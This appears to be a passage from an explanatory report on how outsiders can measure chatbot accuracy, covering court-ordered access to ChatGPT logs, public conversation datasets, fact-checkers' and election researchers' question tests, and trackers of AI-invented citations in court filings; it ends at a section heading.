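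The publishers then sought the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. In a second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dated November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards were not enough: de-identification, which strips out names, passwords and other identifying details, and the protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence they receive from each other. She also pointed to a similar suit by music publishers, in which the court had Anthropic produce an entire sample of 5 million records.

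OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample. Its better argument was that very few of the conversations were relevant to the lawsuit. OpenAI's (2025) objection, filed on November 24, cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include conversations in which people with no part in the lawsuit drafted intimate letters, asked about their immigration status or managed their money. OpenAI called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" by a federal district court.

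OpenAI also cited a law review article on the failure of anonymisation, although it had just spent more than two months de-identifying the sample. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* makes the same point, calling both of Wang's safeguards "nonsense" and arguing that someone can usually connect much of an "anonymized" dataset back to individuals with a little work. This objection is especially serious for chat logs, because people describe their own jobs, families and illnesses in them, and those descriptions remain after the names are deleted.

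District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's order on such questions only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to weigh privacy against relevance from scratch.

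Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the reasoning he endorsed. Wang had counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a third safeguard. She had also found that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still matter, because OpenAI's defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Measuring how often ChatGPT recites news articles requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't as well.

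According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs, from the period before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

Few people can read the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's November post lists the Times' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire as having access. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, adds that access controls are meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

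### What the sample could reveal about accuracy

An auditor could estimate ChatGPT's overall error rate from about 10,000 of the 20 million conversations. The full sample is useful for estimating the error rate on a single subject. If one conversation in 2,000 were about children's medicines, for example, the sample would contain 10,000 such conversations, enough for a separate estimate.

The publishers also got a sample that the developer did not choose, which no reader of a system card gets. OpenAI had offered two alternatives, but neither would have been much use for measuring accuracy. One was a keyword search for news articles, which would have returned an unrepresentative set of chats. The other was "high-level data" classifying how people used ChatGPT, which would have contained no answers to check.

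However, the sample contains only conversations that OpenAI had retained, and people may well be more likely to delete chats about their health or marriage than chats about recipes. It also leaves out business customers and software that calls the models directly. Its newest conversations date from November 2024, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so any analysis of the sample would describe models that most users no longer use.

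The publishers also dispute that they got the sample they asked for. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), says the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had selected. They also allege that before the suit began, OpenAI already had about 78 million de-identified conversations, which it used internally to study copyright problems. The same report says the court called the sample "unusable" because of heavy redactions. A Russian report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), attributes the complaint that the data was unfit for analysis to the publishers,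 which seems more likely because they filed the motion.

These are one side's allegations. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In its running account of the case, with entries up to October 30, 2026, OpenAI says it complied with the order and does not mention the sanctions request. Both alleged defects would matter to an auditor. A sample is no longer random if the company under examination can swap records in and out, and nobody can check a birth date in an answer if the person's name has been redacted.

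Even if the sample were perfect, the public would probably not learn an error rate from this case. OpenAI acknowledges that the Times may not make the data public outside the court process, so a consultant who graded the answers could not publish the result. The consultants also have little reason to measure accuracy, because the dispute is about copying and unfair competition, and a wrong answer about kidney disease doesn't help either side. An error rate could become public if an expert included it in an unsealed filing or testified to it at trial, but there may never be a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the judge had yet to rule on summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial.

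### Conversations that users agreed to share

Researchers can obtain conversations without going to court by asking users for them. The best-known result is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to users who explicitly agreed to let them collect and release anonymised transcripts. The *WildClaims* dataset draws on these conversations.

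The offer attracted an unusual group of people. The free chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, so users had to know about the site and have some reason not to use ChatGPT directly. Anyone with a private legal or medical problem had good reason to avoid a service that publishes what they type. The conversations also predate much of what people now do with chatbots, such as giving them long tasks that involve many tools.

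A second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher used it to build AuthenHallu, a set of 400 real dialogues with two questions and two answers each (*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, 2025). Human annotators labelled all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%). At least one hallucination appeared in 163 of the dialogues (40.8%).

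Those numbers are not a good guide to today's chatbots, mainly because most of the dialogues came from small open models from 2023. Vicuna-13B produced 45.75% of them, and similar models, such as Koala and Alpaca, produced most of the rest. GPT-4 produced only five (1.25%).

Ren and colleagues also define hallucination broadly, as any answer that is wrong, contradicts itself or doesn't fit the request. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make amphetamine and the model describes the drug instead. They counted 85 answers that, like this one, conflicted with the user's input, nine that contradicted their own context and 157 that contradicted known facts. The share of answers with a factual error is therefore closer to 20% than to 31%.

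The 400 dialogues are not a random sample either. Ren and colleagues kept only English dialogues with exactly two questions, removed toxic ones and any with redacted names, and dropped topics that mostly involved writing code or stories. They sorted the remaining dialogues, about 25,600, into 24 topics and took those nearest the centre of each, which favours typical requests over odd ones. The average topic has only about 17 dialogues, so the error rates by topic, such as 36% for medical and health information, are very rough.

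The labels are uncertain even though people did the checking. Three annotators with computer science degrees independently labelled the first 200 dialogues, and their agreement was moderate (0.59 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them labelled the other 200 alone. An expert in medicine or law might have caught errors that the annotators missed.

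### New answers to old questions

The age of the answers matters less if researchers keep only the questions and have a current model answer them. An outsider could run OpenAI's deployment simulation this way, using WildChat instead of private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how much this substitution reduces the simulation's accuracy.

One study used 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to forecast how often they would misbehave after release. The forecasts differed from the rates OpenAI later measured by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. If the real rate is 100 cases per 100,000 answers, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 41 or 244.

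Predictions from WildChat are too imprecise to tell most pairs of models apart. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can't see the models' private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

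The test covered misbehaviour rather than factual accuracy in general, and WildChat might predict error rates better or worse than it predicted misbehaviour. Whether a model answers a history question correctly doesn't depend much on who asks it. But error rates vary a lot by subject, and WildChat reflects the subjects that a self-selected group asked about in 2023 and 2024. If a developer published its current mix of subjects, researchers could partly correct for this by reweighting the conversations. It is also unclear how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models, since all of its users were talking to ChatGPT.

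### Summaries instead of conversations

Developers can already publish how often users discuss each subject without releasing any chats. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic and language, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software groups similar notes into clusters, and a model writes a title and short description for each. Clio discards clusters that come from too few users, and another automated check looks for remaining private information. Anthropic's analysts then see a hierarchy of topics and how common each one is. The company's first large analysis covered a million conversations with its Claude chatbot. The most common topic was building web and mobile apps, at about 10%.

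These counts don't measure whether the answers were true. An accurate chatbot and an inaccurate one would produce the same chart if people asked them the same things. Nobody can use Clio's summaries to check the answers afterwards either, because the privacy steps remove the necessary details. For example, the summary "Users ask about the side effects of heart medication" is safe to publish, but it omits the drug, the dose and the answer.

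Clio can also sort conversations by any other feature that a model can judge from the text, so Anthropic could add a label for answers that look wrong and report their share for each topic. Humans would need to check those labels, as with any automated grader.

### Checking answers while protecting users

The privacy case against sharing logs is strong. Users did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read what they told ChatGPT, and they could not object individually to an order about a sample that might not include their chats. A leak would also harm them rather than the company or the auditor.

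But an accuracy audit would publish only a number that identifies nobody, and people would have to read far fewer conversations than the publishers asked for. The audit would still need a safe way for people to read them.

The usual first step is to de-identify the conversations. Light redaction leaves some users recognisable, but removing more detail makes many answers impossible to check. An auditor could accept light redaction if the data stayed somewhere secure.

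Statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse confidential census and tax records in secure research rooms, and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenAI wanted the Times to view the chats only in a secure environment under strict legal protocols. An audit could use a similar arrangement, but the auditors would need permission to publish totals. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a legal route to some data from very large online platforms.

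Alternatively, the auditor can write grading instructions for the company to run on its own servers, and the company reports only the counts. No outsider reads a conversation, but the auditor has to trust that the company drew the sample fairly and ran the grader as written. Letting the auditor pick the conversations by number, roughly as the publishers did from the metadata, would help make the sample fair.

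The grader's own mistakes are harder to deal with. Ren and colleagues tested six open models on finding the hallucinations in AuthenHallu. The best overall, Qwen-3-32B, caught 65% of the hallucinated answers, but 37% of the answers it flagged were fine. These rates imply that it flagged about 256 answers, close to the true total of 251 hallucinated answers, but only because its 94 false alarms roughly offset its 89 misses. If a chatbot got 2% of its answers wrong, the same grader would flag about 18% of them all as wrong. The models tested were fairly small and had no web search. A current model should do much better, but its grades would still need human checks.

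A company could allow those checks by asking randomly chosen users whether a vetted reviewer may read one particular conversation. Many would refuse, especially if the conversation covered a sensitive subject, and this would bias the sample. But the company could see which topics people withheld, information WildChat lacked, and weight the results accordingly.

Some privacy measures would rule out most of these methods. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data or keep it longer than it needs to. That would protect users better than any protective order, but it would leave auditors with little to sample. OpenAI's November 2025 post describes plans for encryption on the user's device, intended to make chats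 inaccessible to everyone else, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and human reviewers would see only serious misuse and critical risks. Under those rules, OpenAI's own staff could not check the answers by reading a random sample of those chats unless users agreed to share them.

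## Fact-checkers and broadcasters that test chatbots with their own questions

Anyone can check a chatbot's accuracy by asking it questions and marking the answers, without seeing other people's private conversations. Fact-checkers, broadcasters, consumer groups and election researchers all do this. They choose questions they can answer themselves, so they can mark the answers reliably. But they don't know what other people ask, so their error rates apply only to the questions they chose.

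### How a question test works

1. The testers write the questions and, ideally before seeing any output, the correct answers.
2. They put the questions to the product that the public uses and save every answer, with the date, the account and the location.
3. People grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that explains what counts as a failure.
4. The testers publish the results. If they include the questions, their own answers and the chatbots' outputs, anyone who disagrees can grade the outputs again.

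Testers choose their questions in different ways. The British consumer group Which? used search trends to pick 15 common questions about personal finance. The Open Data Institute, also British, generated more than 22,000 questions from the government website gov.uk, so each came with an official answer. It used them to test 11 models and found that occasional bad answers undermined trust in otherwise capable systems. A test with 15 questions would miss most of those bad answers. But a question generated from a government page is likely to be tidier than one from a real user, such as someone who has just lost their job.

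Some testers put a deliberate mistake in a question to see whether the chatbot catches it. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the real allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, and TechRound reports that Copilot did the same. Real users make such mistakes too, but nobody outside the companies knows how often.

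The second step, using the public product, matters because companies dismiss tests that skip it. In 2024 Proof News tested models on election questions through their APIs, the interfaces that programmers use to build on a model. Its report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, quotes a Meta spokesman who called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2, the Meta model tested, to ask about elections. Meta told CBS News that when it gave the same prompts to its consumer product, Meta AI, most answers directed users to authoritative information.

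Proof News acknowledged that the chatbots might do better or worse than the APIs, but replied that voters may unknowingly use these models through other companies' apps. That is a fair reason to test the API, but the results don't measure Meta AI. Meta's own check has a weakness too, because an answer that sends voters elsewhere avoids errors mainly by not answering. Most of the 2026 tests below cover products that search the web and do answer.

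### Full Fact's daily questions

In an August analysis, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages.

Errors before and after a fact check is published mean different things. Before publication, the chatbot has to assess the claim from whatever else is online, which may be mostly the claim itself. Afterwards it only has to find the article and use it, so an error at that stage is a failure at a much easier task. A chatbot that is right only after publication depends on fact-checkers to do the work first.

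Full Fact later wrote that the models had made "dozens of major errors" in this trial, and cited these errors as a reason for building a regular test. The claims that fact-checkers investigate are unusually hard, while the regular test uses more ordinary questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the plan to ask leading models the same questions every day, record the answers and publish the results in full.

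The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026, after ten weeks of daily questions. Staff graded several leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of the questions asked for simple facts and others concerned contested subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The rubric has five criteria:

- factuality: are the claims accurate, and do they represent the evidence correctly?
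- transparency: does the chatbot cite good sources, admit uncertainty and separate fact from opinion?
- timeliness: is the information current, and does the chatbot recognise when it may not be?
- consistency: does the chatbot give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- civic responsibility: is information on democratic questions balanced and free of amplified misinformation?

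The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the sensitive subjects. But certain errors recurred. Some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ among its four nations. For example, a grader without local knowledge would probably accept an answer saying that prescriptions cost money, which is true for most adults in England but not for anyone in Scotland.

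Despite the report's title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases". In one of them, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. But someone who tests a chatbot only once can miss even occasional inconsistency. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking every day for a week gives a 79% chance of seeing it at least once.

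### Why an answer changes overnight

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question on two days even if nothing about it has changed, because language models generate text partly at random. If it answers a question wrongly one time in five, it will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday 16% of the time by chance alone. A tester can measure this variation by asking the same question 20 times within an hour.

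The web may also have changed. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for, read and cited when asked about the 2026 US Senate races. They explain that a model's training ends well before polling day, so current information has to come from pages it finds when asked. If Monday's answer cites a page that Sunday's didn't, a change in the search results is a likely explanation.

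Or the company may have changed the product. It can replace the model, edit its standing instructions or send some questions to a cheaper model, all without changing the name on the screen. A tester who sees a chatbot answer wrongly every day until the middle of September and correctly every day after that can be fairly sure something changed, but it is much harder to find out what. If the citations are the same before and after, a change on the web is a less likely cause, but the model, its instructions and the software around them all remain possible causes.

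*How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) also reports such changes. Researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions about the election and collected over 16 million responses. They found significant shifts that coincided with model updates and campaign events. An accuracy figure from August of an election year may therefore be out of date by November, when most people vote.

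Daily repetition has a statistical cost, because asking a question again provides less information than asking a new one. With $n$ answers in total, $m$ answers to each question and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, the test is about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Asking 22 questions on each of 70 days produces 1,540 answers from one chatbot. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 43 independent ones. For an error rate of 14%, the margin of error is then about 10 percentage points, rather than the 1.7 that 1,540 independent answers would give. This margin applies to the chatbot's error rate on other questions of the same kind. For the 22 questions themselves, the daily test is far more precise.

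Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, which lets readers challenge the grading. But a chatbot that searches the web can now find the appendix, and a company can fix those 22 answers without improving anything else. Testers can avoid this by keeping some questions secret until they stop using them.

### Seven products before the US midterms

The American group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest test of chatbots' voting information in 2026. Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October the test had produced 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races for the House, the Senate and governorships.

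The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered the candidates' backgrounds and policies, who was likely to win, and the voting rules. This is better than inventing questions, because people type these phrases into a search box. But someone talking to a chatbot may instead write a paragraph about having moved house in September and ask what to do.

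Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

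These averages combine products with very different error rates. On voting questions, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude and Copilot also produced three quarters of the clear errors. If the numbers of answers were again equal, the 5.1% rate for all questions works out to about 13% for those two and about 2% for the other five.

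The gap is too large to dismiss, but it may not come from the underlying models. A chatbot that answers from memory will often give the last election's deadline, an error that searching the state's website usually prevents. Settings, subscription level and the software around the model could explain much of the gap. Knowing how the researchers set up each product would help, but the group planned to publish its full methodology only with its final report, in November.

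From September, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Counting only false statements would leave out these failures and give a better score to a product that refused to answer. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

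The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. In ten races, the researchers added questions based on common attacks against the Democratic candidate. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. A test with only neutral questions would not have shown this change. The attack questions concerned only Democrats, so they can't show whether chatbots treat the two parties alike.

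The source used to check a chatbot's answers can also be wrong. On October 20, Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. The New York Times and other major poll aggregators had also included its numbers. A careful grader who checked the chatbots against those aggregators on October 19 would have marked the fake figures as correct.

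### From 6% to 90% on the same subject

Two other groups tested chatbots on election questions in 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most accurate model overall in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

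| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, September | Could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| ISD, September | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
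| Forum AI, May | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

*The figures from Innovating for the Public Good are for voting logistics, ISD's are for generic prompts in English, and Forum AI's are for election questions in general.*

The first two tests agree more closely than the table suggests. ISD rated 6% of answers outdated and 6% inaccurate, and treated all of them as potentially misleading. That 12% is close to the 13.9% that the American group Innovating for the Public Good found with a similar definition. The group then judged that fewer than half of the errors it found could make someone lose their vote. ISD rated another 16% of answers incomplete or unclear, and these make up most of its 29%.

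*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which is consistent with ISD's 29%. A reader could easily take that headline figure to mean that nearly a third of the answers were false.

Forum AI's 36% is harder to reconcile with the others. Its questions ranged more widely, and longer answers have more room for a wrong date or number. Forum AI also used AI judges. Its *Introducing NewsBench* explains that the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. Across all topics, the judges found a factual error in about 30% of answers. If the 86% applies to that verdict, they could be wrong about 14% of answers, and the true share with errors could be as low as 16% if all their mistakes were false alarms or as high as 44% if all were misses. The agreement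 might also be lower on examples not used to adjust the judges.

The States United Democracy Center, an American group that works on elections, studied nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026. It found improvements, but the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Under a rubric that required this, most answers could have failed. Reasonable testers will disagree about whether a correct answer that doesn't mention the official site should count as a failure.

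Scores that combine several criteria are the hardest to interpret. In its finance test, Which? gave up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility, so an answer could get no marks for accuracy and still score 80 out of 100. According to TechRound, Which? gave Google's AI Overviews 70%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. These scores measure overall quality, so 70% doesn't mean that 30% of AI Overviews were wrong.

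In early 2026, The New York Times commissioned a test of how AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, answer general questions. Google says 2.5 billion people use the summaries each month. According to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, between 37% and 56% of answers, depending on the model behind the feature, made claims that their cited sources did not support. The group calls these figures "error rates", but an unsupported answer can still be true.

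### When the graders have a stake

The largest test by broadcasters is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages with questions about news and current affairs, and professional journalists reviewed the answers. The BBC had earlier found errors in the assistants' output, and the study extended that work to see whether the problems also occurred elsewhere and whether they had lessened.

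The reviewers assessed factual accuracy, sourcing, whether the assistant separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and whether it gave enough context. They concluded that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" in every language, territory and product tested. Because so many newsrooms took part, one strict editor or one badly served language can't explain the result. An English-only test could have missed the problem in other languages.

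The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for audiences and draw on their journalism. The EBU's toolkit based on the study mentions news organisations' interest in "protecting their brand". A journalist may be quicker than an ordinary reader to object when an assistant shortens a story or leaves out the broadcaster's name. This is unlikely to affect a judgment about whether a minister was misquoted, but it could easily affect one about whether an answer had enough context.

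Dewey Digital has a different interest, because campaigns would presumably pay for advice on how to appear in AI answers. Its head, Tim Chambers, said there was much to learn from the data "to prepare for AI strategies". The firm therefore has a reason to stress how much chatbots matter, but no obvious reason to prefer one chatbot over another.

A tester's stake in the results does not prove bias, and anyone can easily confirm many of these errors. For example, ISD found that Muse Spark, a Meta model, twice gave the date of the 2026 election as November 4 instead of November 3. When the criteria are less clear-cut, testers can hide the product's name from the graders, have two people mark each answer independently, and publish how often they agree. They could also invite the companies to contest individual verdicts before publication.

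Some testers publish only combined results to avoid singling out a company. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false claims and reports one total for all the chatbots. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* justifies this by saying that every major chatbot it tested was vulnerable, and that individual scores would draw attention to the worst performer and away from the flaws of the whole industry. But if one chatbot is wrong about voting a third of the time and another a tenth of the time, a voter choosing between them needs their individual scores.

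### Ordinary users and the alternatives

Even a careful test may miss the answers other people get, because testers use their own accounts and chatbots may adjust their answers to a user's location, language, earlier conversations or stated politics. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by three researchers, Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, to study these effects. The researchers said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about the chatbots' accuracy or bias, because they were still developing rigorous ways to analyse the data. Testers can create accounts for imaginary users in different places, but they can't easily imitate someone who has been talking to the same chatbot for two years.

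Companies' policies on which questions their chatbots answer also affect how to interpret an error rate. Nix reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. A chatbot that starts answering questions it used to refuse will make more errors in total, but may still help more voters than before.

Error rates also don't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. To find that out, a test must compare the chatbot with an alternative. NPR and NewsGuard ran such a test in August 2026, using false stories spread by foreign states. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly disputed the stories and exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than traditional search results did. The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the traditional results,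 though they too rejected the false stories most of the time.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) also found, in an experiment, that people learned roughly as much about politics from a chatbot as from their own searches. This is good evidence that chatbots don't leave voters worse informed overall. It is weaker evidence about rare but serious errors, because a chatbot can teach someone a lot about the candidates and still give them the wrong date to vote.

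### What companies could disclose

A version identifier on every answer would help testers most and cost little. It should change whenever the company changes the model, the standing instructions or the search system, and users should be able to see it or export it with the conversation. Programmers using an API can often request a dated version of a model. Users of the consumer product usually see only a general name, so a tester can't tell whether Monday's answer came from the same system as Sunday's.

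The identifier would be more useful with a public log of changes. An entry such as "updated how the assistant finds state election websites" would let a tester rerun the relevant questions the next day. Companies that try out several versions on different users at once might not be able to announce them all, but they could still label the answers and explain each version after the trial ends.

Testers also need to know what people ask. If a chatbot is wrong on 14% of questions about voting logistics and 4% of questions about candidates, its error rate on a test split evenly between the two is 9%. But if only a tenth of users' election questions are about logistics, the error rate for users is 5%. Any outside tester could correct for this if the company published the share of questions on each topic. Anthropic's Clio summaries already count topics without releasing conversations, though testers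 would need finer categories, broken down by language and country. They would still have to guess how people phrase their questions.

Companies could also mark whether an answer used a web search and whether the user's location or history influenced it. An outsider could then check whether Claude did poorly on voting questions because it answered without searching the web. If so, the company could fix the problem before the next election simply by having Claude search when asked about voting.

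These tests will matter only if they continue. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that the public and policymakers need constant monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it. Podimata told Fortune (2025) that studies like the one that collected 16 million responses should become "a staple of every election" in the United States. Full Fact plans to publish further reports over the next year. It can repeat the same questions as long as it has staff to grade the answers, but it must rely on the companies to tell it when their products have changed.

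## Invented citations in court filings, research papers and consultants' reports

Outsiders catch AI-invented citations more often than most other fabricated claims, because court filings and research papers are usually public and anyone with the right database can look up a reference. The opposing side in a lawsuit also has a strong reason to check. If it finds a fake case, the judge may describe the problem in a written decision, and researchers can later count these decisions.

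### From a brief to a fine

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in federal court in New York. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit, and the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist and quoted from them.

Avianca's lawyers and the court both questioned the cases. The plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm for defending the citations as well as for filing them. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

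Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his own as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of case law, imported the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer checking the citation could have found it there.

Opposing lawyers don't always read a brief closely enough to catch invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges asked the city's lawyer why she hadn't reported the fabrications in the plaintiff's brief. She said she had read it but focused on the part that concerned the city.

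### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. An accusation by the other side isn't enough for inclusion, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

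An entry doesn't mean the court punished anyone. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers.

In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin says he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Social Science Space points out that he hasn't openly documented the details, which makes it hard to tell how many decisions he misses. The total has more than tripled in a year:

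| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

*The December figure comes from Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the May figure from the database itself, and the other two from Vaquill and Robert.*

New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in almost eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

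Some of this decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases must date from before 2026. But in December 2025 the database held 712 cases and was growing by five or six a day, so it can't have held more than about 900 at the end of that year. Charlotin must have added some 2025 decisions months later, and he will probably do the same for the autumn of 2026.

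People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count (59%), and lawyers are involved in 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, which would require knowing how many filings each group writes with AI.

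The legal databases offer a rough check on how complete Charlotin's list is, because Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on decisions that discuss fake citations. UNC Law Library compared the three counts for the United States in early June 2026:

| | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The federal counts are close, which suggests that all three find most of the relevant federal decisions, but the state counts differ by more than a factor of two. State courts hear the vast majority of US cases, so even the list of *detected* errors may have large gaps for state cases.

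### Why the count is not an error rate

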